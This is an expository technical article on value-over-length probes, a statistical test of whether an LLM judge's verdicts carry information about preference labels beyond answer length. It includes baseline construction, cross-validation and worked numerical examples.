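# Value-over-length probes: testing whether a judge adds information beyond answer length

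## Judges, labels and why length is a rival explanation

A value-over-length probe is a statistical test for automatic evaluators of text. Developers of language models use these evaluators, usually language models themselves, to decide which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is. They check an evaluator by comparing its decisions with decisions they already trust, often made by people. But people often prefer the longer of two answers, so an evaluator that responded only to length would still agree with them much of the time. The probe estimates how much an evaluator's decisions help predict the trusted ones once the answers' lengths are known.

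### What a judge does

A judge is a model or procedure that scores answers or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the practice and describes its two basic forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. Grading scales better, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but a score may miss a small difference that a side-by-side comparison would catch. Scores can also be converted into pairwise results by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. A verdict is the judge's output on one item, whether a choice or a score.

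A label is the reference answer used to check a judge's verdict. It may record a human preference or a verified fact, such as which of two solutions to an equation is correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which verdict and label match. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched the human votes 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, these figures drop to 66% and 63%, and chance agreement drops from 50% to 33%, so interpreting an accuracy figure requires knowing how ties were treated. The word "accuracy" also does not imply that the labels are right. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses it for agreement with human preferences, which the paper treats as a noisy target.

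Pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The usual remedy is order averaging, which combines the judge's verdicts from both presentation orders so that a preference for either position cancels out. Order averaging does not remove a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better, order averaging lowered the mean accuracy of 50 judges from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the drop to removing a position bias that had partly hidden a length bias.

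### A rule that never reads the answers

Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A rule that always picks the answer with more characters would score 70%, twenty points above chance, without using the answers' meaning. If a language model judging the same pairs also scores 70%, we can't tell from that score alone whether it uses anything besides length.

The figure of 70 is realistic. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found that MT-Bench's annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, a classifier that sees only length reached 62% on MT-Bench and 59% on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. The 70% figure may be higher than the 62% because Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only comparisons with at least two votes and a clear majority. After order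 averaging, the 50 open-weight judges averaged 70% on MT-Bench and 62% on the Arena votes, so the average judge beat the length-only classifier by less than three points on the latter.

*AlpacaEval*, a tool that ranks instruction-following models with an automatic judge, includes the rule of always choosing the longer output among the evaluators it compares. It measures how often each evaluator matches the majority label of four human annotators on about 650 pairs of outputs. It also records how often each evaluator chooses the longer output when the two lengths differ by more than 30 characters.

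| Evaluator | Agreement with human majority | Chooses the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 79% |
| A single human | 65.7% | 64% |
| Always the longest | 62.2% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 59% |

A single human annotator scores 3.5 points higher than the rule, while ChatGPT scores five points lower, even though it processed both outputs in full.

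A surface feature is a property of a text that can be identified without assessing its content. Length is the simplest example, and bullet points and headings are others. When a surface feature predicts the labels this well, it could also explain any judge's accuracy, and a better accuracy figure from the same items will not necessarily rule that out. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise people who build benchmarks that a high score is not evidence of judgement if a heuristic that ignores the thing under test can also pass.

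### From verbosity bias to length control

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their quality warrants. The preference for longer answers is often called verbosity bias. Researchers have worried about length for nearly as long as they have used language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time (two of 23 answers). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise an exact copy, and their failures came when the repetition was reworded.

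*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a judge's preference for longer answers could affect a leaderboard. AlpacaEval did not originally correct for length, partly because human annotators showed a similar preference. But developers can exploit an automatic judge in ways that human annotators would probably resist. The same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of its comparisons against the baseline when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The paper's correction, a regression that estimates the win rate at equal lengths, narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%.

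Better judges have reduced the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the candidate answers fixed and compared judges from two model families: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. When answers on LLMBar were padded with a fixed, innocuous string, measured verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Position bias shrank too, though MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The bias results come from a single dataset and one kind of padding, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The paper also argues more generally that when a system's score moves after a change of judge, accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the new judge is more capable, has a different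 bias or fails on a different slice of the data.

Some recent judges show no overall preference for longer answers, at least on some data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests GPT-6 on 1,135 pairs of clearly unequal length from RewardBench, a collection of labelled preference pairs. GPT-6 picked the longer answer in 49.4% of them, and the longer answer was labelled as preferred in 49.9%. GPT-6's accuracy stayed above 90% whether the rejected answer was much shorter than the preferred one, much longer or about the same length, a pattern that a preference for length cannot produce. Another judge from the same generation, gpt-6-luna, slightly favours shorter answers in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026). Judges can therefore favour either longer or shorter answers, and so can labels. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran the always-longer rule on five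 public preference benchmarks, and it scored below chance on every one.

### Accuracy, bias and information beyond length

Three questions about a judge are easy to confuse: whether it is accurate, whether length biases its verdicts, and whether its verdict adds any information about the label once the answer lengths are known. Almost any combination of yes and no is possible.

Researchers measure length bias in several ways. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, lengthen an answer while trying to keep its meaning, and count how often the judge's verdict stays the same. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, takes the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the longer response and subtracts the share in which humans do. Its judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, which would count as no bias if humans had done the same. A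 third measure, from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), is a judge's accuracy on items where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on items where the shorter one is right. Here is that measure for four imaginary judges on the 100 pairs from before, 70 of which have the longer answer as their label.

| Judge | Right when longer is preferred (of 70) | Right when shorter is preferred (of 30) | Accuracy | Length bias, in points | Best accuracy from length and verdict together |
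|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always longer | 70 | 0 | 70% | +100 | 70% |
| Coin flip | 35 | 15 | 50% | 0 | 70% |
| Even-handed | 49 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Leaning | 68 | 18 | 86% | +37 | 86% |

Someone who knows only which answer is longer can score 70% by always choosing the longer one. The last column gives the best score that person can reach after also learning the judge's verdict. They can improve only by switching to the shorter answer when the judge picks it, and switching helps only if the judge is right more than half the time in those cases. The leaning judge picks the shorter answer 20 times and is right in 18 of them, so its verdicts add 16 points despite its marked length bias. The coin flip adds nothing, even though it has no length bias.

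The even-handed judge clearly responds to something other than length. The longer answer is preferred in 70% of all pairs, but in 84% (49 of 58) of the pairs where the judge picks it. When the judge picks the shorter answer, it is right in only 21 of 42 pairs, so following it instead of choosing the longer answer doesn't improve accuracy. Accuracy reflects new information only where that information changes a decision. Knowing the size of the length difference, or having a graded score from the judge instead of a choice, can let the verdict change more decisions.

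Real judges show the same pattern. Llama 3 70B, in the AlpacaEval figures above, chose the longer output 15 percentage points more often than humans did and still beat the always-longest rule by more than five points. ChatGPT chose the longer output less often than humans did and did worse than the rule. CLM-v0.1-8B, an open model that selects answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text), is a clearer example of an unbiased judge that adds little. Nandakishore found that it chose the longer response in 47.6% of pairs, and in 45.3% of those where the shorter one was correct. Swapping the order of the answers changed 0.02% of its decisions. An audit of only position and length bias would rank it among the best judges available, but its accuracy on pairwise benchmarks was close to chance, ranging from 47.5% to 59.3%.

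Looking only at accuracy is the opposite mistake. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing judges by accuracy or by correlation with human preferences can hide each judge's idiosyncrasies. Three of the four models it compared had a length bias. Measuring both bias and accuracy is useful, but neither shows whether a judge's verdict adds information beyond answer length.

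### The test

The value-over-length probe tests whether a judge's verdict adds information about the label beyond answer length. It compares two predictors on the same held-out items, which were not used to fit either predictor. The length-only baseline predicts each label from the answer lengths alone, while the joint model uses both the lengths and the judge's verdict. The gain over length is the joint model's accuracy minus the baseline's. A paired bootstrap gives an interval for this gain by resampling whole items, keeping both predictors' results on each item together. If the whole interval lies above zero, the verdict carries information about the label that the lengths do not.

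The name "value-over-length probe" is descriptive and has no known originator. The logic is older, and *Conditional probing* (2021) sets it out for a related problem, measuring what a model's internal representation reveals about a property beyond what a baseline already reveals. The method compares a predictor given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and the representation, so information already in the baseline doesn't count as the representation's contribution. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's own score doesn't measure that contribution. For example, the coin-flip judge is 20 points less accurate than the length rule, but its gain over length is zero, because a predictor given both can ignore the coin.

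A value-over-length probe differs from an activation probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to find out what information they contain. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained activation probes on the 50 judges whose verdicts matched the adversarial LLMBar labels only 45.6% of the time. The probes reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Activation probes require access to the judge's internals, whereas a value-over-length probe needs only the answers' lengths, the verdicts and the labels, so anyone can run it on a judge offered through a commercial interface. It measures what the verdict conveys to the person who receives it, so a judge may score zero even if its activations contain much more information.

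## Building the length-only baseline

The probe measures what a judge's verdict adds to the length-only baseline, so if the baseline misses part of what length can predict, the judge will look better than it is.

### Units and features

Length can be measured in characters, words or tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares judges with human ratings, counts characters. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark whose answers mostly run to 1,000–2,000 tokens, counts tokens. The unit rarely changes which of two English prose answers is longer. It can when the answers contain different kinds of text, because code, tables and many non-English scripts tend to use more tokens per character. Computing the baseline in two units takes little effort and shows whether the choice affects the result.

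The simplest feature is the sign of the length difference, which shows only which answer is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* splits its pairs this way to measure length bias. The raw difference also shows how large the difference is, and the log ratio expresses it as a proportion. A pair of answers with 50 and 100 tokens has the same raw difference as a pair with 1,050 and 1,100, but the natural log of the ratio is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. The log ratio is also nearly the same whether length is counted in tokens or characters, as long as both answers average about the same number of characters per token.

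Logistic regression turns a feature into a probability. With x as the log of answer A's length divided by answer B's, the model is:

P(label favours A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

We fit the coefficient β to the labels. A positive β means that longer answers tend to win, and a negative β means that shorter ones do. The formula has no intercept, so swapping A and B turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. With an intercept, the classifier could learn that the preferred answer came first in 55% of the pairs, which has nothing to do with length.

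This classifier picks A whenever βx is above zero, so it always picks the longer answer or always picks the shorter one, depending on the sign of β. The raw difference and the log ratio always agree on which answer is longer, so both give the same accuracy as the sign of the length difference alone, provided the fitted β has the same sign in each case. Here, the size of the difference affects only how confident the prediction is. In the joint model, it can also change the prediction, because a large length difference can outweigh the judge's verdict where a small one would not.

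### Learning the direction from labels

Even if the classifier's choices depend only on the direction, fitting is still necessary because the longer answer is not always the better guess. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, so always picking the longer one would score about 20%. A judge with 60% accuracy would seem to beat length by about 40 points against that second baseline, but it would be about 20 points worse than always picking the shorter answer.

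The direction probably results from how Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. The adversarial part has 319 pairs. For the largest group, 134 pairs, they had a relatively weak model, LLaMA-7B, answer an instruction, then paired its answer with a reply, usually from a stronger model, to a similar but different instruction. The second answer tends to be more polished, but it answers the wrong request.

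Zeng and colleagues then showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based evaluators in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They never selected for length. But evaluators that favour longer answers will mostly be right on pairs where the longer answer is better, and the filter removed those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the correct answer would tend to be the shorter one.

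Other benchmarks show the opposite pattern. In *Long-form RewardBench*, short answers are noticeably more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones. Many of the chosen responses came from proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so length may partly reflect which model wrote the answer. Nandakishore found that the always-longer rule scored below chance on five benchmarks. A rule that is right 40% of the time is right 60% of the time when reversed, so a score well below chance is also evidence that length predicts the label.

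### Cross-validation grouped by prompt

Because the labels set the direction, the baseline needs testing on labels that were not used to fit it. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the items into five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier fitted to the other four. The baseline's accuracy is the share of these held-out predictions that are correct.

All pairs from the same prompt should go in the same part. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models (models trained to score answers), as supplying one chosen and three rejected responses for most prompts. Turning these into three pairs uses the same chosen response three times. If two of the pairs are in the training data and the third is in the test data, a flexible classifier that sees both lengths can learn that, say, a 412-token answer wins and use that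 to predict the test pair. MT-Bench has the same problem on a larger scale, since its roughly 3,000 votes concern only 80 questions.

A classifier with a single coefficient can memorise little about particular answers, so ungrouped folds do little harm. The risk grows with the number of parameters. If the analyst enters each pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position, the two copies also have to be in the same fold.

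### The surface-confound score on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram calculated this baseline for eight benchmarks. They call the cross-validated accuracy of a length-only classifier the "surface-confound score" and use it to predict where activation probes will improve on a judge's verdicts. Their probes are logistic regressions with five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients. They don't state the unit of length or whether they grouped the folds by prompt.

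The table sets their scores beside the average accuracy of 50 judges. "Raw" is the accuracy of the judges' stated verdicts before order averaging.

| Benchmark | What the pairs contain | Length only | Judges, raw | Judges, order-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | A chosen and a rejected response | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | A good answer and a worse one that looks better | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% |
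| RewardBench, easy | A chosen and a rejected response | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Answers to two-turn questions, with human votes | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers from anonymous models, with users' votes | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| JudgeBench | A correct and an incorrect answer from one model | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Answers compared for safety | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% |
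| HH-RLHF | Answers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% |

With raw verdicts, the average judge does worse than length alone on four benchmarks and about the same on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Order averaging puts it ahead on six of the eight, by about 2.5 to 10 points, but it stays far behind on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. As the coin-flip judge showed, these differences do not measure what the judge adds beyond length.

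The judges in these averages are open-weight models, ranging from the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to Mixtral 8x7B, and the figures don't describe the strongest models. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 73.1% across the four groups of adversarial LLMBar pairs with a plain prompt, and 82.8% with their best prompting strategy. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than the 79.9% achieved by always choosing the shorter answer.

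Cross-validation tends to push a classifier slightly below chance when its feature carries no information, so HH-RLHF's score of 49% doesn't mean that length misleads. Suppose the longer answer wins exactly 50 of 100 pairs, and one test fold of 20 pairs happens to contain 12 of those wins. The other 80 pairs then contain only 38, so the classifier learns to pick the shorter answer and gets 8 of the 20 test pairs right. If the test fold had contained 8 wins, the classifier would have learned to pick the longer answer and again gotten 8 right.

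### The 96% on RewardBench 2

The score for RewardBench 2 is high enough to need an explanation. Mukherjee and Sitaram write that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 "were built so that length predicts the label". The construction described above makes this plausible for LLMBar, even though Zeng and colleagues never selected for length, but nothing similar in RewardBench 2's format explains its score. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), the benchmark has one correct and three incorrect completions per prompt, and its creators built or verified each subset differently.

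The benchmark therefore has no ready-made pairs, and anyone who wants them must choose which incorrect answers to use. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) takes 32 questions, eight from each of four subsets, selects one rejected response for each question, and lists the index of every response so that others can rebuild the pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's appendix describes their version only as "human pairwise" and doesn't explain how they formed the pairs.

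That step can create a length cue where none existed. Suppose the lengths of a prompt's four answers are unrelated to correctness. The correct answer will be the longest for a quarter of the prompts. If the analyst always pairs it with the longest incorrect answer, it will be the shorter of the two for the other three quarters, and a length-only classifier will score 75%. Nothing suggests that Mukherjee and Sitaram chose pairs this way, and this rule alone would not produce 96%. But until the pairing is known, their score is best treated as a property of their pairs, not of RewardBench 2 as a whole. Anyone who runs a value-over-length probe on RewardBench 2 should recalculate the baseline on their own pairs.

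The cue is mostly length, whatever produced it. Nine surface features, including length, formatting and lexical markers, predicted the RewardBench 2 labels with 98.0% accuracy, only two points more than length alone.

### Removing the cue by design

A benchmark's creators can also choose answers so that length predicts very little. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took difficult questions with verifiable answers and sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. If the two responses had come from different models, a judge could have relied on differences in style. Across the 350 pairs, correct responses average 562.29 tokens and incorrect ones 561.16.

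Length can predict which answer is correct even when correct and incorrect answers have the same average length. If the correct answer were 10 tokens shorter in 90 of 100 pairs and 90 tokens longer in the other 10, the averages would be identical, but always picking the shorter answer would score 90%. The length-only classifier checks for this. Its 52% accuracy on JudgeBench shows that the sampling worked and that little of a judge's accuracy there can come from length. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting, even though Tan and colleagues counted a judge as wrong if it changed its choice when the answers swapped places.

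A drawback of Tan and colleagues' design is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs from GPT-4o but only 44.8% on a second set made from its own responses.

Another approach is to vary length deliberately. *RM-Bench* (2024) uses the same model to generate the chosen and rejected responses and adds versions of both in controlled styles. *Beyond Rubrics* describes a benchmark of this type with a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one gives nine pairs per prompt. If each style is reliably longer than the one before, the chosen answer is in the longer style in three pairs, the shorter style in three, and the same style as the rejected answer in three. A rule based on length is then right on half of the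 six pairs with different styles. Answers in the same style can still differ in length, so the baseline is still worth calculating.

### Single answers

When a judge grades one answer at a time, the baseline's only input is that answer's length. The label may be whether the answer is correct, and longer answers might be more or less likely to be correct. The classifier now needs an intercept, because the share of correct answers can be far from half.

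In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how well output length separates correct from incorrect answers. Eight open-weight models answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times each. Althoubi graded the answers by exact match, since a grader biased toward longer or shorter answers would bias the labels. Separation was measured by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

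On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, length alone reached an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, depending on the model. The range was 0.757 to 0.965 across all the open-ended mathematics benchmarks and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to answer format. Output length varies widely and follows problem difficulty in open-ended mathematics, but it varies much less on multiple-choice questions.

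This probably also explains why length can be so informative here and nearly useless on JudgeBench. Althoubi's figures compare answers to different problems, and harder problems tend to produce both longer outputs and more errors. Both answers in a JudgeBench pair respond to the same question, so its difficulty can't separate them. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that grading one answer at a time leaves no length cue to tell candidates apart. That holds for two answers to the same question, but length can still predict the label in data pooled from many questions.

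Other signals can be proxies for length. Counting hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside any new signal, because a signal that doesn't beat length "has not been shown to measure anything length does not".

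The relationship with length also carries over poorly from one dataset to another. The AUROC for length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks. Two of those four are multiple-choice, so the change of format probably accounts for part of the fall. Even so, each new set of items needs its own length baseline.

A high AUROC doesn't always mean a large gain in accuracy. The reasoning models in Althoubi's study solved about 95% of the MATH-500 problems on a single attempt, so a classifier that labels every answer correct is right about 95% of the time. Length can improve on that only by identifying answers that are more likely wrong than right. When the labels are this uneven, accuracy may not reflect what length or a verdict contributes, and AUROC is the more sensitive measure for both.

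### A baseline fitted to the labels it predicts

Unlike the judge, the baseline learns from labels in the benchmark on which it is scored. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that their length-only classifier would make a poor judge for this reason, and point out that its accuracy drops to 52% on JudgeBench. A classifier that learned on LLMBar to pick the shorter answer would do worse than chance on MT-Bench, where it would be right in only about 38% of pairs. The judge works on new questions without any labels, so it seems unfair to hold it to the standard of a rule that needs them.

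The baseline measures how well length predicts a particular set of labels, so it has to be fitted to some of them. Cross-validation keeps each label out of the data used to predict it. The joint model is fitted to the same labels in the same folds, so access to labels doesn't favour either side of the comparison. The objection would be decisive if anyone proposed to use the baseline as a judge, and it does rule out ranking the two directly. On RewardBench 2, length scores 96% and the average judge scores 68.4%. This gap shows that accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence of a judge's ability to assess content, not that length is the better evaluator.

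A fixed rule that always chooses the longer answer is still useful for testing whether a judge beats what an evaluator could achieve without labels. AlpacaEval makes this comparison. Reporting the fixed rule beside the fitted baseline also shows how much of the baseline's accuracy came from learning whether to favor longer or shorter answers.

### Baselines that are too weak or too flexible

A baseline that always picks the longer answer, or always the shorter one, can underestimate how well length predicts preferences. Suppose that in 150 of 200 pairs the longer answer is less than twice as long as the other, and annotators prefer it in 105 of them. In the other 50 pairs it is more than twice as long, and they prefer it in only 15. Always picking the longer answer is right 120 times, or 60%. Picking the longer answer only when it is less than twice as long, and the shorter one otherwise,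 is right 140 times, or 70%. Suppose a judge follows this second rule and ignores everything else about the answers. Compared with the first rule, the judge appears to add ten percentage points of accuracy beyond length, even though its verdicts depend only on length.

Bins are a simple way to capture such patterns. The analyst sorts the pairs by length ratio, divides them into groups and lets the classifier learn a direction for each group. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorts items by output length into four equal-sized bins and measures judges' accuracy in each. It uses equal-sized bins because fixed intervals can leave some bins empty or badly unbalanced. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer, but on another, DR-Bench, all four judges were more accurate around the second-shortest quarter than at either extreme. These results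 concern judges' accuracy rather than the labels themselves, but they give some reason to doubt that the effects of length always run in one direction.

Whether longer or shorter answers are preferred may also differ between parts of a benchmark. In the RewardBench pairs that *JEV-as-a-Judge* used, the longer answer was preferred about half the time, so always picking the longer answer, or always the shorter, would have scored about 50%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier scored 77% on their own selection from RewardBench. The two selections may contain different pairs. But a pooled figure near 50% can also arise when longer answers are preferred in one subset and shorter ones in another, and a classifier could exploit that pattern if it was given the subset or could infer it from the lengths. Calculating the baseline separately for each subset would reveal the pattern.

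A length-only baseline can also overfit if it is too flexible. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time whatever the difference in length, and the analyst fits 40 bins to 200 training pairs, about five per bin. In some bins the shorter answer will win most of the five by chance, and the classifier will learn to pick it there. Its accuracy on new pairs will average about 63.5%, compared with 70% for always picking the longer answer. Like a baseline that is too simple, this one understates how well length alone predicts the winner, so a joint model that can use a good verdict from the judge may get credit for accuracy that length alone could have provided.

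Scoring the same 40 bins on the pairs used to fit them produces the opposite error. The classifier would appear about 74.6% accurate because it picked whichever direction happened to win in each bin. A judge would then have to beat a figure that length can't reach on new data, which could hide a real contribution. With a few hundred pairs, a single coefficient and a four-bin version are reasonable candidates, and the analyst should choose between them using only the training folds.

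## Adding the judge's verdict and measuring the gain

The joint model is the length-only baseline with one more input, the judge's verdict. For a pair of answers A and B, let x be the length difference, measured as a log ratio, and let v be the verdict, coded +1 if the judge picks A and −1 if it picks B. The model is:

logit P(label favours A) = b·x + c·v

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so this is the baseline's formula with a second term. The coefficients b and c are the weights of length and the verdict, each with the other held fixed.

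The model still has no intercept, which is right as long as the order of the answers is random and the verdict isn't biased toward either position. If the judge saw each pair in only one order, v still contains its position bias, and an intercept in both models can offset some of it. Averaging the verdicts from both orders corrects for this bias before the fit.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a closely related method. It ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar in both answer orders and fitted a cross-validated logistic model on the judge's output to correct for length and format. That correction was meant to improve the verdict, whereas here the fitted model is used only to measure what the judge adds beyond length.

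### The gain over length

The analyst fits both predictors on the same training folds and scores them on the same held-out pairs. With n held-out pairs:

gain over length = (pairs the joint model gets right − pairs the baseline gets right) / n

Pairs on which the two predictors make the same choice cancel out. The gain depends entirely on the pairs where they differ.

The baseline needs its own fit, because setting v to zero in the fitted joint model can badly understate how well length alone predicts the winner. Take the leaning judge from the earlier table of four imaginary judges, which favoured longer answers and was right in 86 of 100 pairs. Using only the sign of the length difference, the fitted joint model has c = 1.97 and b = −0.23. The length coefficient is negative, even though longer answers win 70% of the time, because it offsets the judge's excess preference for them. With v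 set to zero, this model would pick the shorter answer in every pair and score 30%, so the gain would appear to be 56 points instead of 16. *Conditional probing* avoids this error by training a second classifier from scratch, either on the baseline's input alone or with a constant in place of the other input.

### Constructed example A

The following numbers are invented. A benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 650. The judge picks the longer answer in 585 of those 650 pairs and in 210 of the other 350.

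| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 585 | 65 | 650 |
| Shorter answer is better | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

The length-only baseline always picks the longer answer and scores 0.650. The judge is right 585 + 140 = 725 times, so it scores 0.725.

The joint model always makes the same choice as the judge, because the answer the judge picks is usually better in both columns. That answer is better in 585 of 795 pairs (74%) when the judge picks the longer one, and in 140 of 205 (68%) when the judge picks the shorter one. The joint model's accuracy therefore equals the judge's, 0.725, which is a gain of 0.075 over length. All of the gain comes from the 205 pairs in the second column, where the joint model is right 140 times and the baseline 65 times.

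The fitted coefficients lead to the same choices. When x is only the sign of the length difference (+1 or −1), b is 0.13 and c is 0.90. Since c is larger, the choice matches the verdict whenever the verdict conflicts with length.

### The limit of a two-way test

The joint model and the judge have the same accuracy in example A, and this is not a coincidence. Suppose the model's only inputs are the sign of the length difference and a verdict without ties. Then the model can distinguish only whether the judge picked the longer or the shorter answer. Let p and q be the numbers of correct verdicts when the judge picked the longer and the shorter answer, respectively, and let m be the total number of pairs in which it picked the shorter one.

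- The judge is right p + q times.
- The rule of always picking the longer answer is right p + (m − q) times.
- The joint model can do no better than p plus the larger of q and m − q, provided the longer answer is usually better when the judge picks it.

So the joint model's best accuracy equals the judge's accuracy or the baseline's, whichever is higher. The gain is the judge's accuracy minus the baseline's if the judge is more accurate, and zero otherwise. Where shorter answers tend to win, as on LLMBar, the same result holds with "longer" and "shorter" exchanged.

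The proviso excludes the rare judges that are consistently wrong. A judge that is wrong about every pair scores zero, but a joint model can reverse its verdicts and score 100%, more than length or the judge could reach alone.

For ordinary judges, then, the gain measured by the coarse version of the probe is the judge's accuracy minus the accuracy of length alone, or zero if the difference is negative. This severely limits the probe when length is a strong predictor. Mukherjee and Sitaram's length-only classifier scored 96% on their RewardBench 2 pairs. If the sign of the length difference alone is that accurate, a judge's two-way verdict could raise accuracy only if the judge were more than 96% accurate. A judge that was right 90% of the time, including on many pairs where length misled, would show a gain of zero.

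Using the size of the length difference removes much of this limit. Suppose that in half of the pairs the two answers differ greatly in length, and the longer one is better 85% of the time. In the other half, the lengths are close and the longer answer is better 50% of the time. The judge is right 65% of the time in both halves.

| | Large difference | Small difference | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
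| Length only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Judge | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| Joint model | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.750 |

The judge is less accurate than length overall, so the coarse test would show no gain. The joint model can use length when the difference in length is large and the verdict when it is small, and it gains 7.5 points.

A logistic model with one coefficient per input can represent this switch. Suppose the longer answer is twice as long in the first half, the two answers are almost the same length in the second, and the judge's errors don't depend on which answer is longer. The coefficients are then about b = 2.5 and c = 0.62. The verdict outweighs length when |x| is below 0.62 / 2.5, or about 0.25, meaning the longer answer is less than 28% longer. Beyond that point the model picks the longer answer whatever the verdict.

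Published tables sometimes contain enough detail for a rough version of this calculation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* groups its RewardBench pairs by the ratio of the two answers' word counts. Where one answer was at least about twice as long as the other, the longer was preferred in 388 of 760 pairs. Where the mismatch was smaller, excluding pairs within about 15% of each other, the longer was preferred in 178 of 375. The best length rule for these two groups picks the longer answer in the first and the shorter in the second, and is right in 585 of 1,135 pairs, or 51.5%. GPT-6 was right in about 91% of the same pairs and above 90% in each group, a gain of close to 40 points over this baseline. That is far larger than the gains of the open-weight judges discussed earlier, partly because length predicts preference so poorly in these pairs. The paper calls its breakdown exploratory and gives no intervals,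 and the accuracy figures come from one presentation order.

### Ties, missing verdicts and scores

Order averaging produces ties even when the judge hardly ever declares one. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge, Phi-4, compared continuations of web text. It could call the two about equally good, and did so in 0.3% of calls. But a model won a match only if the judge favoured it in both orders, and 22.8% of matches ended in a tie because the verdicts from the two orders disagreed.

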